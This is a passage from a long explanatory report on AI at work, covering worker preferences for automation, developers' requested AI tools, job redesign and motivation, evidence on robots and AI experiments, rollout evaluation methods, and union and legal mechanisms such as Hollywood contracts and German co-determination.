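Here *w* lists the value of every item, Σ describes the noise, and *M* describes how easy each item is to improve and how much working on one item also improves others.

The researchers tested the ingredients on OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice tests for language models. They had a language model pick the five broad O\*NET work activities closest to each test item, then valued the items using WORKBank's ratings. Only 6 percent of the automation weighting fell on activities where workers welcomed both automation and augmentation. For every mathematics item, they found a general-knowledge item with a higher value based on workers' ratings.

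The mathematics result is hard to believe. The tasks workers most wanted automated include recording corrections to pay (4.60) and calculating an online shop's revenue and expenses (4.40), and a system that is bad at arithmetic can't do either. The study sorted tasks into 24 activities, such as "processing information", which are too coarse to capture the need for arithmetic. Half of its measure of value also comes from the Stanford agency question, which doesn't measure preference.

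The researchers measured value, ease of improvement and noise separately and did not calculate final weights. They also estimated ease of improvement and noise from models far smaller than today's leading ones. So the formula is more useful for now than the findings. A company that makes payroll software could apply the formula to its internal tests, taking *w* from a survey of payroll clerks about the tasks those tests cover.

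### What Microsoft's developers asked for

A desire score doesn't specify what a system should do or where it should stop. *To Copilot and Beyond* comes closer by analysing the written answers in the Microsoft survey about where software developers did and did not want AI. The researchers used three language models to find and count themes in the answers, reviewed the themes, and identified 22 systems that developers wanted. The paper's percentages are shares of the respondents who gave a substantive answer about each kind of work.

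| Kind of work | Systems requested |
|---|---|
| Development (353 people) | Cleaning up old code in small, reviewable steps (50.1%); checking quality while code is being written (27.8%); gathering evidence on the cause of a bug (19.5%); mapping how the code fits together (18.4%) |
| Design and planning (223) | Turning an agreed design into a work plan (30.5%); proposing alternative designs (27.8%); checking a design for risks (20.6%); recording why past decisions were made (19.7%); drafting design documents (15.2%) |
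| Quality and risk (155) | Writing tests for changed code (44.5%); giving a first review of changes (23.2%); suggesting security fixes (21.9%); collecting evidence for compliance checks (14.2%); warning of risky changes (11.6%) |
| Infrastructure and operations (101) | Sorting alerts and investigating outages (40.6%); setting up software delivery (33.7%); ranking maintenance jobs (16.8%); sorting customer support requests (11.9%) |
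| Documentation and collaboration (157) | Keeping documents up to date with the code (45.9%); guiding new colleagues (30.6%); drafting updates for different audiences (12.7%); comparing options in early research (11.7%) |

These percentages can make a request seem more common than it was. Half of the 353 people who wrote about development wanted help cleaning up old code, but that is about 22 percent of the 816 people who completed that part of the survey.

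The bug-investigation system shows how specific the requests were. It would start from an error report, collect the relevant logs, find the recent change most likely to have caused the fault, and offer several explanations with a stated level of confidence. Once an explanation had passed a check, the system would propose a small fix and a test. It would not apply the fix, because the engineers insisted on reviewing any change to the code. They wanted the system to collect evidence so that they could spend more time judging it.

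Four conditions came up across the systems: each should work within a stated limit and stop at any decision a person should make, show the source of its output, flag uncertain output, and have access only to what it needs. The researchers call this pattern "bounded delegation", in which AI takes over the work around the craft but not the craft itself. The Stanford question, about handing over a task completely, would have missed most of these requests.

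The researchers expect this boundary to persist because people drew it even around work they thought AI could do. That is plausible where people want to stay accountable for decisions. But many people also mentioned AI's unreliability, and the researchers accept that this part of the boundary may move as models improve. Some of the requested systems may already exist. A company planning to build one should check whether people who have tried similar tools still want the same limits.

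AI tools had also increased one of the needs on the list. Software developers spend about a tenth of their day writing code, yet most AI tools focus on that part. Faster coding leaves more code to review, test and document, and many of the 22 systems would help with that backlog. A company that automates one popular task should expect demand for help with the work that follows it.

### How the system should behave

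Workers may welcome automation of a task and still dislike the system that does it. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, 202 workers and 197 technology professionals, mostly in software, data and AI engineering, rated 12 traits that an AI system might have for a given task, each on a five-point scale between two opposites. The next table gives the largest gaps between the two groups' ratings, counting a sector only if its gap was statistically significant and at least half a point.

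| Workers wanted AI to be more | Developers aimed for AI that was more | Sectors with a gap (of 19) | Average gap in those sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Polite | 16 | 1.62 |
| Tolerant | Strict | 5 | 0.89 |
| Practical | Imaginative | 2 | 0.85 |
| Flexible | Determined | 9 | 0.74 |

Politeness is the only issue on which the two groups disagreed across most of the economy. The averages leave out sectors where the groups roughly agreed, so they make the other gaps look more widespread than they are. The disagreement over strictness was largest in community and social services, education and management, where people often have to make exceptions. A teacher, for example, might want software that lets them easily accept late coursework.

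The sector figures, like the study's findings on enjoyable tasks, rest on GPT-4o's simulated ratings. When the researchers used only the human ratings, the politeness gap was almost the same, but some smaller differences changed. The developers also described how they would design a system, not one they had built, so commercial products may be less polite or strict than they described. A short, direct answer can also be polite, so forcing people to choose between directness and politeness may exaggerate the disagreement.

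Still, the politeness gap is easy to act on. The researchers describe a production engineer who asks about a fault and gets long, courteous speculation instead of a checklist. They recommend making short, plain answers the default and letting users ask for more detail or warmth. A company can compare the two styles by measuring how long people take to find and correct the system's mistakes. Workers and developers agreed that AI should adapt to the user, be thorough and be open to challenge, so developers can build in those qualities without much argument.

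### Why developers build something else

A developer who accepts all this evidence may still build for the Red Light zone, mainly because the worker is seldom the customer. Suppose a firm employs 200 payroll clerks at $30 an hour. They want to hand off correcting old pay errors, which takes each of them 20 minutes a month, but keep answering colleagues' questions about pay, which takes each of them five hours a week. Automating the corrections would save 200 × 4 hours × $30 = $24,000 a year. Automating the questions could save 200 × 250 hours × $30 = $1.5 million over a 50-week year. A software company will therefore make far more by selling the firm a system that answers the questions, even though the clerks don't want it.

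Li and colleagues saw signs of this in newer data on Y Combinator companies. Within their 35 high-desire occupations, startups focused more than researchers did on customer service representatives and financial managers, and Li and colleagues suggest that the money attracts them. But these occupations all had average scores above 3, so the comparison shows which wanted work startups prefer and doesn't cover startups that target unwanted work.

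The availability of data also draws developers away from what workers want. Software companies can learn from huge amounts of public code, but the records a payroll clerk uses are held by private firms. Even at Microsoft, much of the difficulty in building the 22 systems was that they would need local knowledge people often hadn't written down, such as a team's habits and the reasons for old decisions. Real records were also scarce for JobBench. In its harder set, only 51.7 percent of the source files are real public records, and the rest are synthetic.

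Developers also prefer tasks whose results they can check. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, which makes coding agents easier to train and sell. Checking whether an agent has briefed a new colleague well is much harder. JobBench excludes duties that its designers couldn't grade, so even a benchmark based on workers' wishes favours checkable work.

This last preference can benefit workers, because someone still has to check the output after the sale. If a system drafts client letters whose errors are hard to spot, the clerk who signs them takes on the risk and perhaps more work than before. Developers have good reason to delay automating a task, even one workers want automated, until people can check the results easily. Showing sources and stating confidence, as the Microsoft developers requested, could make that possible sooner.

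Revenue is the hardest of these pressures to resist, but a developer can sometimes choose a market where building what workers want also brings in revenue. Self-employed tax preparers who want software to schedule their appointments can buy it themselves, and will stop paying if it doesn't help. When the buyer is an employer, the developer can at least let each worker turn the system on or off for each task. Average desire scores hide a lot of disagreement, so even a Red Light task may have enough willing users to support a product, and the others can keep doing the work themselves.

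## Redesigning the job and checking what happened to it

An employer could automate only the tasks its workers wanted automated and still make their jobs worse. Workers rate tasks one at a time, but in a working day each task affects how the others feel. After choosing a system, the employer also has to plan the job that will remain, then check whether it turned out better than the old one.

### What people lose along with a disliked task

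A call-centre worker who handles complaints might hate typing a note after each one. If a call lasts six minutes and the note takes four, the worker takes six calls an hour and spends 36 minutes talking to customers. If software writes the notes and the phone system connects the next caller at once, the worker takes ten calls and talks for the full 60 minutes, with no pause between angry customers.

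Disliked tasks can provide other things too, and a deployer that knows about them can often supply them in another way:

| What the task provides | Example | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | Typing notes between complaints | A fixed gap between calls |
| Contact | Walking to the storeroom for parts and chatting on the way | A short team meeting, or jobs that need two people |
| Training | Checking hundreds of routine contracts, which teaches a junior lawyer what a normal one looks like | A share of contracts that juniors still check by hand |
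| Context | Taking vital signs, which lets a nurse notice that a patient looks worse than the numbers suggest | Protected time at the bedside |

Workers rarely mention these benefits in a survey about automation, because they answer it with the tedious part of the task in mind. A deployer is more likely to find them by watching a few shifts and asking, "What else happens while you do this?" The deployer can also let some workers drop the task for a few weeks and ask what they miss.

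The effects of lost training can take years to appear. Matt Beane, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied how trainee surgeons learn to operate with robots. In a conventional operation, the senior surgeon needs help, so the trainee does dull work such as holding back tissue and sees the operation up close. With a robot, the senior surgeon can control the instruments alone from a console while the trainee mostly watches. Writing in The Conversation, Beane points out that working with trainees takes experts' time and money, and that many new technologies make trainees' involvement optional. Some of the surgical trainees resorted to what he calls "shadow learning", practising out of sight with little supervision.

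American surgeons performed more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, 73 percent more than in 2012, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020). Beane's research doesn't show how much worse the average trainee became, but any hospital can compare how many minutes trainees spend operating before and after it buys a robot.

The employer also has to decide what to do with the hours the machine frees. *Work Redesign*, a research review, contrasts two approaches to job design. One makes jobs simple and repetitive, which can make staff cheaper to train and pay, and easier to replace. The other, which psychologists developed partly in response to the dissatisfaction this caused, tries to make the work itself motivating. An employer that automates one task after another may end up with simple, repetitive jobs without choosing them, because workers are left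 with whatever the machines can't do.

### A score for the whole job

The best-known model of the second approach comes from two organisational psychologists. Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, tested it on 658 employees. In their *job characteristics model*, a job can motivate people through five features:

- *Skill variety* is the range of skills the job uses.
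- *Task identity* is how far a person completes a whole piece of work with a visible result.
- *Task significance* is how much the work affects other people.
- *Autonomy* is the freedom to decide when and how to do the work.
- *Feedback* is how clearly the work itself shows people whether they are doing it well.

The first three make work feel meaningful, autonomy makes people feel responsible for the result, and feedback lets them know what the result was. Hackman and Oldham expected people who want challenge and growth to respond most strongly to all five. The model combines workers' ratings, usually from 1 to 7, into a *motivating potential score*:

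score = (variety + identity + significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Oldham, Hackman and Pearce report that jobs with higher scores tend to have more satisfied and more motivated workers.

Suppose a bank's loan officers rate all five features 5, so the score is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The bank then introduces software that collects applicants' documents, as the officers had asked, and also decides the simple cases. Officers now see only the difficult cases, in an order the software sets. They no longer follow a customer from application to decision, so identity falls to 3, and autonomy falls to 4. The new score is (5 + 3 + 5) / 3 × 4 × 5, or about 87. The score has fallen 31 percent, even though three of the five ratings haven't changed and the officers are glad they no longer have to collect documents.

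Later research has supported the model's five features but found no evidence that the multiplied score predicts satisfaction or motivation better than a plain sum. In the example, the sum falls from 25 to 22, or 12 percent, which looks much less alarming than the drop in the multiplied score.

The choice of formula can even change which rating the bank should restore. Suppose it can restore only one of the two to 5. Restoring autonomy would raise the multiplied score to 108, compared with 100 for identity, but the plain sum would be higher with identity, at 24 rather than 23. The bank would do better to show the officers all five ratings and ask which loss bothers them more.

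The five features also leave out pay, security, physical strain, pace and contact with colleagues. A call-centre worker might give the same five ratings before and after the pauses disappear, so a deployer needs to ask about these things too, along with the task-level questions about meaning and pointlessness. The model is still useful because identity and autonomy are partly features of the whole job, and a survey of separate tasks can miss them.

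### Robots and the quality of industrial jobs

The broadest evidence on how machines affect meaning and autonomy at work comes from a study of industrial robots in Europe. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023; published in *Research Policy* in 2024) combined surveys of workers in 14 industries and 20 countries in 2010, 2015 and 2021 with counts of the robots each industry used.

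A simple comparison could mislead because a struggling industry might both buy robots and treat its staff worse. The researchers therefore used a *quasi-experimental* method, which relies on differences that resemble an experiment but that no researcher assigned. They predicted each industry's robot use from the robots the same industry had added in the other countries. For example, the trend in robot use at French and German car plants should not depend on the problems of car plants in Spain.

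Doubling the growth in robots reduced how meaningful workers found their jobs by about 0.9 percent and their autonomy by about 1 percent. The researchers measured autonomy by whether workers could choose the order, method and speed of their tasks. Declines in workers' sense of competence and in their relationships at work were less consistent.

These effects are small. The meaning index has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so a 0.9 percent drop is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. To show how the effects could add up, Nikolova and colleagues consider the food industry, with 74 robots per 10,000 workers, catching up with the car industry, with 629. They estimate a 6.8 percent loss of meaning by multiplying the percentage increase in robots by the effect per percent. But 629 is about three doublings of 74, which at 0.9 percent each would reduce meaning by only about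 3 percent.

The averages hide differences between workers that a deployer can act on. Workers with repetitive tasks accounted for the whole loss of autonomy, while people who worked with computers lost none. The researchers think this is because computer users control the machine, although the survey question could also cover someone whose computer tells them what to do next. Loss of meaning was spread more evenly across workers with different tasks and skills.

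Nikolova and colleagues also review earlier studies of robots at work. In American cities that adopted more robots, workplace injuries fell but mental health worsened. In Germany, one study found that work became less physically demanding and mental health did not change, while another using the same survey found that mental health got worse. Work also became more intense in European regions that added more robots. Like the side-loading refuse truck, industrial robots can make a job both safer and less satisfying.

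The European surveys questioned different workers each time, so they can't show how any one person's job changed. Like other surveys of workers, they also miss people who lost their jobs to machines. In a summary for Brookings, an American research institute, the researchers cite a study of six European countries that found one robot could displace 3.4 workers.

### How one machine changes different jobs

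A machine's effect on workers also depends on their jobs. Nikolova and colleagues summarize a 2012 case study of a hospital pharmacy that installed a robot to dispense medicines. The pharmacists received medicines faster and had more time to advise patients, which made their work more interesting. Their assistants had known where every medicine belonged, but after the change they mostly loaded packets into the robot, which showed them where to put each one.

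The technicians gained status because the robot often stopped and only they were allowed to repair it, even though some assistants knew how. The hospital could have given those assistants some of the repair work without buying anything. A survey of the whole pharmacy might have shown no average change in job quality, because the pharmacists' and technicians' gains could have cancelled out the assistants' losses. A deployer should therefore report results for each job separately, even when the groups are small.

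Japanese nursing homes provide a more encouraging example. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston tracked which robots homes used over time and for which tasks. Homes that adopted robots employed more people and kept them longer, and care workers shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks. These homes also used fewer physical restraints and had fewer residents with pressure ulcers. The link with staffing was strongest for monitoring robots, which watch residents so that staff don't have to keep checking on them. This fits the case of the Japanese care workers who put a lifting robot in a closet because they objected to losing physical contact with residents, which a monitoring robot doesn't take away.

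Well-run homes may be more likely to buy robots, which would explain some of these links. Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, addressed this quasi-experimentally, using regional differences in robot subsidies. They too found that robots made it easier to retain staff and increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. But regular nurses' monthly pay fell, which they considered consistent with a lighter workload. Eggleston, Lee and colleagues (2026) again found easier retention and more flexible employment, and concluded that robots "may not be detrimental to workers".

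Retention is useful evidence because it records what people do rather than what they say in a survey. But it can't show whether a nurse with fewer hours is happier or just poorer. Machines can also create problems for staff. In a research brief on the nursing home study, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston report that robots used to help residents move about were associated with more falls.

### Experiments with help from AI

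Only a few studies have randomly assigned people to work with AI and then measured how the work felt. In four experiments reported by Fortune (2025), Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues had a total of 3,500 people do tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did the second alone, while others did both alone. After switching from ChatGPT to working alone, people reported 11 percent less intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the work for its own sake, and 20 percent more boredom.

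A system can therefore make work duller even on tasks it isn't used for. A manager who has AI draft staff reviews may then find ordinary writing duller than before. The experiments covered short tasks, so the effect might wear off after a month, or it might build up. Deployers can find out by asking workers to rate both the automated tasks and the ones they still do by hand.

The way people share a task with AI also matters. In an experiment by Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story alone one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. The researchers randomly assigned them to three ways of working on the second day:

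- *Approval only.* The AI produced the ideas, outline, draft and edits, and the student accepted or rejected them.
- *Student plans, AI writes.* The student came up with the idea and outline, and the AI did the drafting and editing.
- *Shared throughout.* The student and the AI worked together at every stage.

Students in the approval-only group were the least satisfied with the process and with the AI, and their stories were rated worse overall than the shared group's. Their average rating of the process's flexibility fell from 5.10 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale, with no comparable fall in the other groups. They also expressed less pride in their stories, and they finished no faster than the others.

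The evidence on satisfaction is weaker than that summary suggests. When the researchers compared how much each group's ratings of the process had changed since the first day, the differences were too small to rule out chance. The approval-only group was also told not to contribute ideas at any stage, a rule few employers would impose. Hosanagar and Ahn suggest that approval may be fine for routine work that nobody takes pride in. A nurse might be happy to approve software's record of vital signs but hate approving its interpretation of test results.

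A widely cited 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student reported that AI made materials scientists more productive but less satisfied. MIT has since disavowed the paper, so its findings are not reliable evidence.

### What workers reported in 2026

Surveys are much more common than experiments, but they are weaker evidence of cause and effect because most ask AI users how their work has changed without comparing those users with similar people who don't use AI.

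*Does AI make work more enjoyable?* (Wilson, 2026) reports a survey of more than 1,500 American workers by the job site ZipRecruiter, in which 52.6 percent thought AI had made their work more enjoyable and 5.5 percent thought it had made it less enjoyable. But 76.5 percent of senior leaders felt more satisfied with their work, compared with 39.8 percent of entry-level staff. Senior leaders were also far more likely to have had training (83.5 against 45.3 percent), and they probably have more freedom to choose which tasks to hand over.

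Only 5.5 percent found work less enjoyable because of AI, yet 30.5 percent wanted less AI in their next job. People may enjoy the tool but dislike the changes that came with it, since half of the workers also faced higher productivity expectations. An employer that asked only about enjoyment would not learn how many workers want less AI.

Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports for the polling firm Gallup that AI users describe gains in speed and creativity but were already more likely to hold high-quality jobs. If AI users are happier than their colleagues, the difference may come mostly from their jobs rather than from AI.

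The time savings from AI are concentrated among a few workers. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a summer 2026 survey of 38,375 American adults, found that 55 percent of workers did not use AI regularly. Another 9 percent reported saving eight or more hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. These are workers' own estimates, and people tend to overestimate how much time a chatbot saves them on short tasks.

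Similarly, frequent AI users interviewed by Gallup spend less time writing and searching for information, according to *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, November 2026). Most noticed no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort their work takes. This is consistent with Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, which describes the benefits of AI as concentrated in individual tasks rather than in how workplaces run. One would expect this pattern if most employers have added AI tools without redesigning jobs around them.

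What most workers want may still not suit many others. Hale (2026), in *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions*, describes staff who now ask AI questions they used to ask their colleagues. An experienced worker may be glad to interrupt people less often, but for a new recruit, asking those questions is also a way to get to know the team and learn the job.

Where the saved time goes is the most disputed question. Several reports suggest that it goes into more work:

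- EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) covers an October poll of 1,068 full-time workers for Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software. Of those who used AI, 46 percent were expected to handle more after they started, and 26 percent spent the time they saved on extra tasks.
- Moore (2026), in *The goal can’t simply be AI usage*, reports that AI users are working up to 90 minutes extra a day. "Up to" describes the most extreme cases, so the typical figure must be lower.
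- Counts, writing for the University of California, describes an eight-month study by Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of a technology company with 200 employees. Staff who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without anyone asking them to.

The Berkeley study is the most informative of these because the researchers watched people at work as well as interviewing them. But it covers only one company, with no comparison group, and technology workers may be unusually keen to take on more work.

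By contrast, a Korean working paper by Donghyun Suh and Samil Oh, which Wilson also describes, found that AI reduced workers' hours by 3.8 percent but hardly changed their output, because they took the saved time as leisure at work. An employer may see this as waste, but for the workers it may be the main benefit. Whether saved time becomes extra work or rest depends on who controls it, so a deployer that wants jobs to improve should decide how to divide it before the system arrives. For example, a hospital could promise that half of the time saved on charting will go to patients and the rest to breaks and finishing on time.

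### Planning the comparison before the system arrives

An employer can get better evidence about its own staff than any of these surveys provide, as long as it starts measuring before it installs anything. Suppose a hospital with 12 similar wards plans to introduce charting software. It could proceed like this:

1. **Write down the aims.** The hospital records what the software should improve, what must not get worse, and how it will use the time saved.
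2. **Measure the starting point twice.** It surveys every ward two months before the launch and again just before it. The survey covers the five job characteristics, enjoyment, pace and contact with colleagues. A teaching exercise based on Hackman and Oldham's work, *Skills Application 4-2*, has suitable statements, including one about being largely free to choose the method and timing of the work. People rate how well each statement describes their job, from 1 to 5.
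3. **Collect records too.** Overtime, missed breaks, sick leave, resignations and charting errors don't depend on how people answer a survey.
4. **Stagger the rollout.** The hospital draws lots to choose six wards that start in March. The other six wait until September.
5. **Survey all 12 wards again** after eight weeks, to catch early problems, and after six months, before the second group starts.

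Drawing lots matters because managers would otherwise tend to start with the most enthusiastic wards, which might have improved anyway. Few organisations can train everyone at once, so the hospital can use the wards still waiting for training as a comparison group.

The hospital can then use a *difference-in-differences* calculation. It takes the change in the wards that got the software and subtracts the change in the wards still waiting for it. The numbers below are invented.

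| Rating from 1 to 5 | First wards: before → after | Waiting wards: before → after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of the job | 3.4 → 3.8 | 3.5 → 3.6 | +0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3 |
| Autonomy | 3.9 → 3.5 | 3.8 → 3.8 | −0.4 − 0.0 = −0.4 |
| Enough time to do the job well | 3.0 → 2.9 | 3.1 → 2.6 | −0.1 − (−0.5) = +0.4 |

The last row shows why the waiting wards are a useful comparison. Every ward became busier, perhaps because of a flu outbreak, and the software protected the first wards from most of the pressure. A manager who looked only at the first wards would wrongly conclude that the software had taken up a little of the nurses' time. The autonomy row shows a loss that a manager could easily miss because enjoyment rose. This may be because the software decides which patient's record the nurse has to complete next, a feature the hospital might be able to switch off.

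The calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the software. The hospital can partly check this with the two surveys taken before the launch. If the groups were already moving apart, the estimate is suspect. Nurses who cover shifts in both groups also make the comparison less reliable. Once the second group has started using the software, the hospital can't use it as a comparison for the first. With three or more groups, it should compare each new group only with wards that are still waiting.

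Results from 12 wards are uncertain, no matter how many nurses answer. If the change in autonomy has a standard deviation of 0.3 points between wards, the standard error of the estimate is 0.3 × √(1/6 + 1/6), or about 0.17, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the autonomy effect runs from about −0.8 to just below zero. If the hospital acted only on statistically significant results, it would miss a true loss of 0.4 about half the time.

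It is better to set a threshold in advance. The hospital could decide to stop the rollout if the six-month estimate for autonomy, or any other rating it promised to protect, is −0.3 or worse. With 12 wards, this rule would catch a true loss of 0.4 about seven times in ten. If the software had done no harm, the rule would raise a false alarm on a given rating about one time in 20. A false alarm would delay the rollout by a few months, which is usually less harmful than leaving hundreds of people in a worse job.

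If the hospital stops the rollout, it should try to fix the new process before removing it. It would interview nurses in the first wards, change whatever they say caused the problem, and measure again after eight weeks. If the estimate is still −0.3 or worse, those wards would go back to the old process. Some harms, such as a rise in serious charting errors, should send them back immediately.

Average ratings can also rise because the unhappiest nurses have resigned, even if nobody's job has improved. The hospital should therefore compare resignations in the two groups, ask nurses who leave the same questions, and include their last answers in the results.

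The condition for reversing course is useful only if the hospital can still go back. It would need a contract it can cancel, a working copy of the old forms, and nurses who still chart by hand often enough to remember how. Above all, it should not cut nursing posts until the six-month results are in, because it would need those nurses to return to the old process.

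## Giving workers a say and a share

The hospital that staggered its rollout promised to stop if nurses lost too much autonomy, but nobody could have enforced that promise. Workers can influence automation through individual choice, consultation, joint design, collective agreements and legal co-determination, each of which binds the employer more tightly than the one before. A weak right can still matter more than a strong one if workers use the weak right before the employer signs the contract for the system and the strong one only afterwards.

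### Choosing whether to use a tool

The simplest arrangement is to let each worker decide when to use automation. A nurse might use charting software for routine visits and write up the complicated ones by hand. This suits tasks that workers disagree about automating, because no single decision would please both the nurses who want to hand over charting and those who want to keep it.

Workers can lose the choice to refuse a tool even if no one formally takes it away. If nurses who use charting software finish twelve charts an hour and the manager sets a target of eleven, a nurse who cannot finish eleven by hand has to use the software. Refusing the tool also does not protect a nurse whose job the hospital cuts because colleagues accepted it.

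Workers have the least choice before they are hired. Since 2023, American film and television producers have needed an actor's consent to make a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of the actor's face, body or voice. *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin for members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, gives "yes" as the "short answer" to whether a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree. A famous actor can decline the scan and keep the part, but a background actor who declines may lose a day's work.

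### Consultation

In a consultation, the employer tells workers its plans, hears their views, and then decides alone. Consulting workers early can catch mistakes that managers would miss, such as a charting form that leaves out something the next shift needs.

German law shows how little a duty to consult workers can constrain an employer. Under section 90 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer must inform the works council, which employees elect, about planned AI systems and discuss them with it, but the council cannot block the decision. According to the law firm Littler, the council isn't entitled to an injunction even if the employer breaches this duty.

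Consultation most often fails because it comes too late, when only training dates are left to decide. Workers also stop commenting when they get no response. An employer can reduce both problems by consulting workers before it chooses a supplier and by publishing each suggestion with a reply and the reason for it.

### Joint design in Scandinavia

In joint design, now called *participatory design*, workers help decide what the system is. It grew out of union projects in Norway, Sweden and Denmark in the 1970s and 1980s.

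DEMOS, a Swedish project that began in 1975, paired researchers with local unions at a newspaper, a locomotive repair shop, a metalworking factory and a department store. The researchers worked for the unions, not management. They helped workers study the computer systems their employers were planning, work out how these would affect their jobs, and prepare demands. At the repair shop, workers objected to a planning system that would have broken skilled repairs into prescribed steps.

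The unions learned to criticise bad systems but had trouble getting better ones, because suppliers sold only what managers had asked for. So the UTOPIA project, which ran from 1981 to the mid-1980s, set out to build an alternative. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and researchers in Sweden and Denmark designed tools for typographers, who laid out newspaper pages by hand, a trade that computers were about to take over.

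Written specifications meant little to the typographers, so the team built mock-ups. A cardboard box stood in for a laser printer, and slides projected onto a screen stood in for a display. The typographers laid out pages with these props and stopped whenever something got in the way of good work. This let them judge a machine that did not exist yet in much more detail than a survey question allows.

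A Swedish supplier built software on these ideas, and the newspaper Aftonbladet tried it out, but it never sold widely. Cheap desktop publishing on personal computers soon let people with no typographic training lay out pages. UTOPIA's methods spread through the software industry, where firms now routinely use mock-ups, often without a union or bargaining, so a company can ask clerks to help improve a screen and still decide alone how many clerks to keep.

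### Collective agreements: Hollywood's writers

A collective agreement is a contract between a union and one or more employers, so a union can take a breach to an arbitrator. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days, partly over AI. When the strike began, the studios were offering only annual meetings about technology, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*.

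The writers' union lists the terms it won on its own page, WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*:

- A company cannot require a writer to use AI software. A writer may choose to use it if the company consents.
- A company must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.
- Text that AI produces does not count as literary material. A company that gives a writer an AI-generated script must treat that person as the first writer, and cannot pay the fee for a rewrite instead.

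These rules allow a studio to generate scripts, but the third removes much of the saving, since the studio must pay the writer as much as if they had started from a blank page. This reduces the studio's incentive to generate scripts, and an arbitrator can enforce the rule without having to decide which parts of writing a machine should do.

The successor contract, in force from May 2026 to May 2030, keeps these terms. Under its memorandum of agreement, WGA (2026), a studio must also notify the union in writing if it sells an outside company the right to train a publicly available commercial AI system on writers' work. If the union asks, the studio must meet to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". The clause doesn't require the studio to pay, and it doesn't cover studios that train their own systems or license scripts to affiliates.

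AI competed with other demands in the negotiations. According to the union's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*, its negotiators accepted a four-year contract, instead of the usual three, to win larger contributions to the writers' health fund. The union expects $280 million in new money from the companies. As a result of the longer contract, writers will work under the same AI rules from April 2026 until 2030, however much the technology changes.

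### Collective agreements: Hollywood's actors

The actors also struck in 2023 and signed a four-year successor contract in 2026. The table compares the main AI terms. It draws on SAG-AFTRA's bulletins for members, including *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024), and on the Association of Talent Agents' summary of the new deal, *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| Issue | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
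|---|---|---|
| Making a replica | 48 hours' notice before a scan (or notice at hiring, if later), and separate consent | The same protections apply when a studio builds the replica from ordinary footage without a scan |
| Using a replica | Consent to a reasonably specific description of the use | The studio can't justify a change by pointing to a script the actor never received |
| Replicas made outside the production | Consent, with pay left to negotiation | At least the day rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a human performance would earn them |
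| Dubbing into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Wholly artificial performers | Notice to the union and a chance to bargain | Studios state that they don't intend to use one in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value" |

The 2026 contract also bars studios from using an actor's replica during a strike if the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work. Without that rule, the replicas could have undermined the union's main source of power.

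The clause on artificial performers is the closest either union came to keeping a task for people. Before the talks, observers expected SAG-AFTRA to demand that producers pay into a fund whatever a human would have earned in the part. Studio sources called this a nonstarter in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. The union settled for a process in which a producer must notify it, bargain, and show that the artificial performer adds significant value even compared with a replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects this to take about a month, which is a costly delay for a studio that has already booked a soundstage.

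The two sides left "significant additional value" undefined. Crabtree-Ireland considers the uncertainty a deterrent, because a studio can't know how an arbitrator will rule. But it could equally hurt actors if the first ruling favors a studio. Loeb & Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence Terms of SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract* (2023) notes that the 2023 contract limited claims over artificial performers to damages. The 2026 contract lets the union seek more than the missing actor's wage. The penalty is still money, though, so a studio with a large enough budget could pay it and use an artificial performer anyway.

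AP (2026) reported that more than 90 percent of voters approved the 2026 deal, but only about 19 percent of members voted. The 2023 deal won 78 percent approval, and 38 percent of members voted. Members vote on wages, pensions and AI together, so neither result shows what actors think of the AI terms. Hollywood's unions are unusual because they cover most of a concentrated industry and can shut it down. Only about one in ten American employees belongs to any union.

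### Co-determination in Germany

Under section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement, not just consultation, to introduce or use technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". If the two sides can't agree, either can go to a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's decision binds both sides, so it can overrule the council's refusal.

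Courts have interpreted "designed" broadly. A device need only be *suitable* for monitoring, as the law firm Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021) explains. Markgraf (2024) adds that the right covers systems that collect performance data unintentionally or only store it. Since most workplace software records who did what, Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper by a textile employers' association, accepts that AI systems regularly need the council's agreement.

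A German hospital's council could insist that charting software send managers no reports on individual nurses and delete its logs after a month, and that nobody use the logs in a disciplinary case. Such terms would make nurses more willing to use the software honestly and flag its errors.

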